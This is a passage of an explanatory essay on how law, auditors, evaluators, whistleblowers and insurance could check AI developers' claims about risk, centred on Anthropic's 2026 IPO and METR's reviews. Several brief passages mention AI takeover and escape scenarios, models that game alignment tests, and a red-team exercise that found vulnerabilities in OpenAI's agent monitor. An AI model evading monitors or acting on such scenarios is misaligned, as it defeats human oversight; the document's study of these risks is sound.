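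Unlike most drug results, some AI results are dangerous to publish because they could help attackers or, as in Ding's model, spur on rivals. So the outside body could keep the details confidential and publish a short summary, as the European Medicines Agency does for refused drugs. The outside body should also have the final say on redactions. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

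Fines like those in the 2007 law would be too small even if officials collected them. A developer that delayed a bad result for 90 days would owe $900,000 at $10,000 a day. If the delay let it sell $10 billion of shares at a price 1% higher, it would gain $100 million. The FDA can also withhold approval of a drug, but developers in the United States don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. Large customers could set a condition, as the medical journals did, and refuse to buy a model unless its developer had registered its tests and filed all the results. A bank or a government department would lose little by requiring this, as long as at least two good developers would comply.

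## What the law punishes and what it leaves alone

The United States has no general law against misdescribing an AI system. Securities laws protect people who buy and sell shares, consumer laws protect customers, and since January 2026 a few state laws have covered catastrophic risk. Whether a misleading claim is illegal therefore depends a good deal on who heard it and what they lost.

### What a shareholder has to prove

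Most shareholder suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities. An investor who sues under it must show all of the following:

- The company made a false or misleading statement.
- The statement was material.
- The speaker knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.
- The investor bought or sold shares in reliance on it.
- The investor lost money because of the deception and not for some other reason.

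The rule also covers private companies, which is why the SEC could sue Nate's founder. Investors in a widely traded company needn't have read a statement to sue over it, because courts have presumed since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the share price in an efficient market reflects what the company says in public.

The executives' knowledge is usually the hardest part to prove. Under a 1995 law, the complaint must contain facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that judges must weigh that inference against innocent explanations, and that the complaint passes if the two are equally strong. But the 1995 law also lets the company withhold internal documents, including executives' email, until the complaint passes this test, so many good cases depend on a leak or a government investigation.

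A company may have to disclose evidence of a problem even if that evidence isn't statistically significant. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of the cold remedy Zicam had predicted strong sales growth while doctors were reporting that patients had lost their sense of smell after using it. Its shares fell by almost a quarter in a day when a television programme covered the reports. When investors sued, the company argued that the cases were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this and let the suit go ahead, since reasonable investors, like doctors, act on weaker evidence. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose model did something alarming in three tests out of 2,000 couldn't argue that the result was immaterial solely because the number was small.

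*Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) helps companies that say nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that new international shipping rules were about to make much less useful. It didn't mention the rules, and its shares fell by about 41% when it announced that customers were giving up storage space. The court held, again unanimously, that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the disclosure. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

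A developer that publishes nine good safety results, omits a failed one, and calls the model thoroughly tested is easier to sue than one that publishes nothing about the failure, because its statement is misleading without the missing result. The decision therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend silence.

### Stricter rules for a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, or leaves out a material fact that the rules required, buyers can sue without showing that anyone meant to deceive them, and usually without showing that they relied on the statement. The company has almost no defence for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly.

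Buyers can recover the fall in the share price from what they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $97 on the first afternoon and later sold at $60 could claim at most $23 a share, because the offering price was $83. Anthropic could reduce that by showing that something else caused part of the fall. Each dollar the price fell below $83 would expose the company and its banks to up to $980 million in claims.

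Only people who can trace their shares to the registration statement can sue under Section 11, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing is easy in the first months after an ordinary IPO, when nearly every share on the market comes from the offering. It gets difficult once staff and early investors can sell too, typically after 90 to 180 days. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion through a separate private placement. Those investors bought unregistered shares, so they would have to rely on Rule 10b-5.

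Shareholders may also lose the ability to sue in court. *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets*, a May 2026 speech by the head of the SEC, defends a policy of no longer delaying a company's listing because the company requires shareholders to arbitrate their claims. Arbitration can be cheaper, but it usually happens in private, and lawsuits are one of the few ways the public sees the internal documents that show whether a company deliberately slanted a claim or made a mistake.

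### Praise, opinions and forecasts

Companies can praise themselves freely if they stay vague. Lawyers call this puffery, and courts assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. The distinction between puffery and a factual claim can be odd in practice. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a March 2025 ruling in a suit by investors in General Motors over its Cruise taxis. Cruise had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The judge dismissed the claims about "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. "Level 4" has a technical definition, so the investors could still try to prove that it was false.

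Pao and his co-authors, who advise companies, conclude that it is safer to use plain, nontechnical language in public. This is sound legal advice, but it is bad for readers because the most informative words are the ones a company can be sued for.

Opinions also get some protection under *Omnicare* (2015), since being wrong isn't enough to make an opinion misleading. But "we believe our model is safe" is misleading if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that would make a reasonable investor see it differently.

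Forecasts get the most protection. The 1995 law protects a public company's forecast if the company labels it as one and includes meaningful warnings. Many courts apply this protection even if the speaker didn't believe the forecast. It doesn't cover statements made in connection with an IPO, or companies that don't yet file public reports. So Anthropic's chief executive has more freedom to make optimistic predictions about 2028 now than he had in October, and OpenAI, which is raising money privately, still lacks the statutory protection. Courts also have an older doctrine that protects forecasts with specific warnings, and it can apply to IPOs.

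### Warning of something that has already happened

A risk factor can itself mislead investors. In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

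The same court ruled against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, according to the shareholders, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without a decision, so the ruling still applies in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Some courts elsewhere are more lenient, reasoning that everyone knows a risk factor is about the future.

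These cases do push companies towards specific warnings, because they give lawyers a reason to change "may" to "have", as Anthropic did in the November amendment about its capability threshold.

### Did the quiet period silence anyone?

US law also restricts publicity before a share sale, so that investors base their decisions on the prospectus. Breaking these rules is called gun-jumping. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, by a former bank employee with money in Anthropic, describes how the restrictions loosen in stages. Before the public filing, a company may not offer its shares, and publicity that stirs investors' interest can count as an offer. After the filing, it can circulate a preliminary prospectus and talk to investors.

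The rules exempt a bare announcement of the sale, ordinary factual business information, and statements made more than 30 days before the filing that don't mention the sale. The SEC can delay an offering if a company breaks the rules, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the text to its prospectus.

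Anthropic was careful in what it said about money. When it filed confidentially for an IPO on June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) could quote little more than a statement that the company had not set the price or the number of shares. On August 17, Anthropic announced that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, but it gave no forecast and did not mention the offering.

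Anthropic's people kept talking about danger. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word such a risk factor. Amodei published his essay on slowing down that month. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. The essay came 44 days before the public filing, outside the 30-day window. But Anthropic published its report on the false police tip and similar incidents on October 9, well inside the window.

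Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, reported on September 14 that a listing in 2026 was still likely despite the uproar. Altman also spoke publicly about listing. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, quotes him calling a listing "ill-advised" three months after OpenAI's own confidential filing. Campbell, in *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, describes Musk tweeting details of a SpaceX deal with Anthropic before SpaceX's sale.

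There is no good evidence that the rules discouraged AI executives from speaking about danger in 2026, and some evidence that they didn't. A lawyer may still have talked someone out of an interview, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The rules could also have encouraged executives to talk about danger. A chief executive who isn't allowed to predict next year's sales can still say that the technology is frighteningly powerful, and investors may take much the same message from that as from a sales forecast.

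The SEC wants to loosen the restrictions. Atkins calls them a "spider web", and a May 2026 proposal would widen the exceptions for ordinary communications, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal, companies will find it harder to blame the quiet period for their silence.

### Laws aimed at risk claims

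California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to banning slanted claims about risk. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not misstate how well it follows its own published safety framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

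Catastrophic risk here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, through routes such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A misleading claim about chatbots and suicidal teenagers would fall outside this definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pao and colleagues list its duties, which include publishing a safety framework, explaining any material change within 30 days, and sending the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements in what they send the state. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it adds outside audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*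 (July 2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out these duties in more detail. Before releasing one of these models, signatories send the AI Office a report on its risks. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information, but these duties mostly concern what developers tell the regulator rather than the public.

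| | Fines possible from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act and code | August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

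A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic, which takes in $65 billion a year. For the smallest company in the $500 million group, the same fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. A claim that raised Anthropic's offering price by one cent would have brought in $9.8 million. The maximum European fine for a company with $65 billion in revenue is almost $2 billion, a much stronger deterrent.

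#### Comparing one document with another

The state laws may matter more for the filings they require. Pao and colleagues point out that plaintiffs can now compare a developer's state filings with what it tells investors. Investors suing Cruise benefited from a similar comparison, because the company's public account of the crash left out the dragging. The judge compared that account with the regulatory record and found the gap sufficient for claims of both falsity and guilty knowledge to proceed, without deciding whether Cruise was guilty.

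Connecticut's SB 5 targets deliberate ignorance by requiring large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of staff members' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk. An executive who has received these summaries can't easily claim later that nobody told her about the risks.

Many of these records are confidential, so shareholders have the same trouble getting them as they do getting executives' email. A state attorney general can read them sooner, but only if someone in that office has the time and technical knowledge to do so.

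### One invented case

Suppose it is 2027 and a Californian developer called Halden has a capability threshold for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In March its testers tell the chief executive there is a 70% chance that the newest model has passed the threshold. In April Halden publishes a risk report stating that the model has not yet passed it. Halden raises money privately in May and holds an IPO in September at $50 a share, repeating the claim in the prospectus. In December it admits the truth and withdraws the model, and its shares fall to $35.

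| Who could act | Rule | What they would have to show | What Halden risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in the May round | Rule 10b-5 | That Halden knew, and that they relied on the claim | Their losses |
| Buyer in the IPO | Section 11 | That the prospectus was materially misleading | Up to $15 a share |
| Buyer on the stock exchange in October | Rule 10b-5; Section 11 if the shares are traceable | For Rule 10b-5, that Halden knew | Losses from the deception |
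| SEC | Several, including some that need no proof of intent | That the claim was materially misleading | Fines and repayment of gains |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | That the claim about catastrophic risk was materially misleading | $1 million per violation |
| New York authorities | RAISE Act | That Halden's filings with the state were misleading | $1 million for a first violation |
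| European Commission | AI Act | That Halden misled the AI Office or neglected its duties | 3% of revenue |
| Customer or the FTC | Consumer law | That the claim misled people about what they were buying | Refunds, orders or penalties |

Halden's best defence would be that "not yet" was an opinion about an uncertain matter. The March memo defeats that defence because it shows the company thought the opposite was more likely. It also defeats California's good-faith exception. The protection for forecasts doesn't apply because "not yet" describes the present.

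If Halden's estimate were 40% instead of 70%, it would believe its own "not yet", and most of these claims would be much weaker. An IPO buyer could still argue that the company should have disclosed such a large chance of being wrong. The attorney general would have to argue that an honest best guess was misleading without the odds. Anthropic's "not yet" in August 2026 was closer to this version, since its private estimate was just below the threshold. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic broke the law.

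Who can sue also depends on which way the share price moves. If investors had taken the December news as proof of a brilliant model and the shares had risen to $60, the IPO buyers would have no loss to recover. The people with a claim would be those who sold in October at too low a price. The investors who sued in *Basic v. Levinson* had likewise sold their shares while the company was denying merger talks. But few lawyers seek clients after good news, so understated capability gets less policing than overstated capability.

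The table doesn't include someone who lives near a laboratory that misused Halden's model. That person could sue over an injury but not over the statement, even if they had moved house because of it.

### Would new SEC rules help?

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying the SEC's 2023 cyberattack rules for AI. A public company would have to report a material AI incident within four business days, on the form for urgent news (the 8-K), and describe each year how it manages AI. The SEC would publish guidance on what counts as material and keep prosecuting AI washing. Congress would also make it harder for huge companies to stay private. Since 2012, a company can have up to 2,000 shareholders of record, up from 500, before it must file public reports, and a fund that pools hundreds of investors can count as one.

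The evidence offered for a gap is a set of 7,856 urgent filings that mentioned AI between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified 4,952 of them as positive in tone and 1,367 as negative, and few mentioned safety. But the form exists largely to announce deals and financial results, so the positive tone is partly to be expected. A comparison with filings on other subjects would show how unusual the AI filings are.

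The proposal would suit a bank whose model misprices loans, but it would do less about Halden. Strauss and colleagues deliberately tie disclosure to effects on the business, not to what they call abstract capabilities, so a company could cross a dangerous capability threshold, lose no customers, and have nothing to report. Their last idea is also somewhat less urgent now that Anthropic is public, but it still applies to OpenAI.

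Partnership on AI's 2026 draft recommendations are more modest. They offer companies in any industry voluntary guidance, rather than proposed SEC rules, on fitting AI into the reporting standards they already use, on the grounds that another standard isn't needed. This approach is cheap and could happen quickly, but it will mainly improve reports from companies that want to be understood, since a company with something to hide can decline to follow the guidance.

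New SEC rules look unlikely for now. The agency has proposed letting public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) reports that Atkins has also suggested protecting companies from some suits over what they failed to disclose. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, Hodgkins, a defence lawyer, describes a "drastic decline" in enforcement. Atkins argues, fairly in OpenAI's case, that lighter rules will bring more companies to the stock market, where they at least have to publish a prospectus.

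The usual objection to more liability is that it makes documents longer without making them franker. By Ortutay's count, risk factors fill 28% of Anthropic's filing, compared with at most 15% of SpaceX's. The difference could reflect candour, cautious lawyers or a riskier business. Strauss and colleagues cite research finding that companies such as Netflix and Salesforce discussed AI risks only in boilerplate. The law encourages boilerplate because a forecast needs warnings to be protected, and adding another warning has little downside for the company.

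But the objection applies to liability for vague warnings. Companies can't pad a date, a test score or a yes-or-no answer about a threshold, although those that volunteer such details take on a legal risk that vaguer rivals avoid, as Cruise did when it said "Level 4". A rule requiring every large developer to state which of its thresholds it had probably passed, and how sure it was, would remove the advantage of being vague. It would need some protection for honest estimates that turn out wrong, similar to California's good-faith exception, or developers would all report that they were unsure.

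Such a rule needn't come from the SEC. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. The safety frameworks and reports that California and New York require are a rough version of one, but the states' fines are about a thousandth of what a serious deterrent would require.

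## Outside evaluators, auditors and staff who speak out

A law against misleading claims does little good unless someone can find out which claims are misleading. Outside evaluators, auditors and the company's own staff are best placed to do that, but the company usually has some power over them.

An auditor whom a company chooses and pays can lose money by reporting bad news. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year from a client and would lose five years of fees, or $1 million, by giving it a failing report. If one false pass in twenty is discovered, the penalty must exceed $20 million to make honest reporting more profitable. If someone re-checks enough audits to discover one false pass in five, the penalty need only exceed $5 million. If the client can't choose its auditor, the auditor loses no fees by failing it, so a small penalty is enough.

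An honest auditor can settle every doubtful measurement in the client's favour and feel that she is being fair. Clients also tend to drop strict auditors, so lenient ones may end up with most of the work even if nobody changes how they audit.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants. At those plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

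Among the plants that still hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty instruments.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut that to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately when the plant wasn't paying them, so lack of skill can't have been the main problem. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

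The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or re-checks. They could also have a second engineer measure the same chimney and get the right answer, an advantage that AI evaluators often lack.

### Bonds whose sellers paid for the grade

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back. The seller of a bond usually chooses and pays the agency, as it did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that turned mortgages into bonds could show a deal to several agencies and hire the ones that offered the best rating. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given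 that rating that year.

Much of this was probably honest error, since the agencies relied on data from decades in which American house prices had not fallen nationwide. The Federal Reserve, which earned no fees from the ratings, made a similar mistake. But an analyst at Standard & Poor's (S&P) messaged a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Better evidence that the fees mattered comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging the sellers of corporate bonds in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. Once sellers paid, S&P's ratings rose to match, mostly for bonds that were of lower quality or on which S&P could expect larger fees.

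### The terms on which METR worked

METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's research in 2026, has largely avoided this problem in its funding. According to METR, it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does make heavy use of free access to AI companies' models. Its donors include charitable foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

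Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Evaluators can also be tempted by jobs at the companies they assess. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a role there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

METR's terms with AI companies have improved. Under some earlier arrangements, companies had to approve its evaluation reports before it published them. Several companies took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without the right to approve the industry-wide report, although METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude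 Opus 4.6 and described the redactions for readers of the public version.

A review in May showed how much an evaluator can learn from access. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a small staff survey. This was probably a slip, but the public had no way to find it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Much of Anthropic's other evidence was not public either. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

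On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people equipment and desks but kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

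Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets that standard fairly well. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also named as an evaluator, has a business helping clients adopt Claude.

#### What Anthropic could hold back

Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of the methods and conclusions in the work it published in November, and that it had more access than it expected. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion about this.

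Anthropic may have had good reasons, because rivals would like to know how it uses its computers, and a lot of research could count as either kind. But the check would also have shown how much the company spends on safety.

METR could at least tell the public that the check had been dropped. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. As in Dye's model, bad news is harder to hide once readers know something is missing.

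METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in two parts. On October 20, six days before Anthropic's prospectus became public, it published a review of the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. On November 5, two weeks before the shares began trading, it published a review of the section on automated research, along with its own assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up.

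The two November documents differ in how much Anthropic withheld. In the review, METR says it has described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. In the assessment, METR also says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The review could mostly discuss the text of a published report, but the assessment had to use Anthropic's internal records to measure the pace of the company's research.

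### What readers must take on trust

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help rivals. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Readers must trust that the hidden evidence supports METR's estimate, that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of evidence, and that Anthropic removed passages for the reason it gave and not because they were embarrassing. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

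There is some reason to trust METR. It concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, which contradicted its host on an important point. An evaluator that cared most about being invited back would have reached a milder conclusion. Anthropic also did not stop METR from publishing the finding.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The same day, in a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December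 11.

Byrne's second request is a good test of Anthropic's explanation. The danger of helping rivals is a strong reason not to publish the evidence but a weaker reason not to show it to a few legislators in private. A second refusal wouldn't show that Anthropic had something to hide, though, because parliamentary committees sometimes leak.

Even full access wouldn't settle every question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about audits before there is much to audit. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could check, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to do well on them. AI evaluators often have to compare one expert's opinion with another's because they have nothing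 like the bank statements that financial auditors use to check a company's books.

Evaluators' findings are more credible when they come from trying to break a system, because an attack that works is convincing regardless of who paid the attacker. In the autumn, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Repairs are harder to confirm. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws affecting its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

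### Reviews that a company can't refuse

When access is voluntary, a company can end it at any time, leaving even an honest evaluator with nothing to evaluate. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help with this. Its trustees elect much of Anthropic's board and can require the company to undergo an outside review. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they don't lose money if a review lowers the share price. But they don't work at the company day to day, so they may learn too late that a review is needed. Their power to require one would be more useful if they also chose the reviewer and saw the results before the company's managers could edit them.

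Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its audits could resemble those in either half of the Gujarat experiment, depending on who selects the auditors and whether anyone checks their work. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat part of each audit.

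Few organisations can audit AI developers, which can make it hard for auditors to stay independent. If only three auditors qualify, each developer will deal with the same ones again within a few years, and an auditor may hope for a consulting contract from the developer between audits. Auditors also need specific commitments to check. If a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards in its safety framework, even an incorruptible auditor will find it hard to fail the company.

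### Staff as a source

Employees can know things that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. At Presto and Nate, insiders pointed out that people were doing the work investors thought AI was doing.

Companies can discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had been prepared to give up about $1.7 million of shares rather than sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares.

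Two months later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive any whistleblower reward. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding such reports, and in 2023 the agency fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over its employment agreements. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit agreements. Lawyers often copy confidentiality clauses from one contract to another, so the wording alone doesn't establish that OpenAI meant to hide anything from regulators.

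The two best-known departures of 2026 revealed less. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who also feared human extinction, stayed at Anthropic. Coxon and the colleagues who stayed may have disagreed more about what to do than about the size of the danger. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

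Robinson was unusually well placed to know whether OpenAI's reports matched what its researchers believed. But the claim that a culture is broken is a judgement, and outsiders can't check it as they could check a claim that a report left out a specific test. People who resign in protest are also a small and unrepresentative group. Most of their colleagues stayed, either because they disagreed or because leaving was expensive.

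#### What the law protects

American law protects some disclosures more than others. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A 2002 law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, even if they only tell a manager. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed, while OpenAI's mostly lack it. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, a stronger federal protection against retaliation has covered only people who have reported to the SEC.

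Neither helps much if the danger is to the public and shareholders haven't been misled. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting employees whose work involves serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can deal with it. It doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

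#### What shares do to candour

Owning shares can keep employees quiet even if nobody threatens them. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of her employer's shares and will receive another $3 million over the next three years if she stays. If her disclosure lowers the price by 10%, she loses $200,000. If the company also finds a reason to dismiss her, she loses the $3 million. For an SEC reward to cover both losses, the penalty would have to be about $11 million to $32 million, and such rewards usually take years. She would get no reward from a fine under SB 53.

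Most of what an employee could lose by speaking out is shares she hasn't received yet, so paying staff more in cash would make it easier for them to speak. A public listing should also help eventually, because staff who have sold some of their shares have less to lose by being unpopular. But they usually can't sell in the first few months after the listing, which is when new investors most need them to be candid.

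Owning shares can also motivate someone to speak up inside the company. An engineer with $5 million in shares who expects a hidden fault to cause a disaster next year has a strong financial reason to get it fixed, but much less reason to tell the public.

### Full details for a few, conclusions for everyone

Under tiered disclosure, a developer gives sensitive details to a trusted body and publishes only the conclusions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that developers use internally. A developer might tell the public that a model writes code and helps with research, and tell a regulator exactly where in the training process the model works and how long it works without supervision. The developer would report benchmark scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came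 first. Some facts could go to auditors at once and to the public after a short delay.

This deals well with the worry about rivals but less well with embarrassment, as Charnock and colleagues concede, because a regulator may be alarmed by what it reads even if few other people see it. A company with damaging information therefore has a reason to withhold it from the trusted body too.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic was already a form of tiered disclosure, and its main weakness was that only one outside group saw the evidence. If each reviewer missed a misleading claim 20% of the time, two working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. But if both read the same documents and the company has left out the crucial one, the second reviewer adds nothing. A second reviewer should therefore be free to choose which records to inspect and which staff to interview.

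The trusted body also has to keep secrets, because Ding's confidential channel for warnings works only if it doesn't leak. Evaluators are attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. A developer could reasonably demand good security before sharing its training records, but it could also use such incidents as an excuse to refuse to share any.

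### Insurance as a price on risk

An insurer is also paid by the company it assesses, but it has a reason to be strict that an auditor lacks, because it must pay if it underestimates the danger. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance could discourage companies from playing down their risks. A developer might tell the public that an accident is extremely unlikely, but its insurer would base the premium on its own examination of the developer's systems. If the premium were public, anyone could compare it with the developer's claim.

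Tomei and colleagues use a formula for investments that can also show how an insurer might set a price. An uncertain return X is worth

E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely it varies) and λ is how much the investor dislikes variation. An insurer with the same preferences would charge the average loss plus λ times the standard deviation of the loss.

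If an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the average loss is $10 million and the standard deviation is about $99 million. With λ at 0.1, the premium is about $20 million. If the chance falls tenfold to 0.1%, the premium falls less than fivefold, to about $4.2 million, because three-quarters of the smaller premium pays for the insurer's dislike of uncertainty. For rare disasters, the premium may therefore be a better measure of that dislike than of the developer's safety.

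Insurers would also struggle to estimate the chance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts have not agreed on how to model AI risks. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody thought to list. A single fault could also affect thousands of businesses that use the same model, so an insurer with many such customers might have to pay all of them at once.

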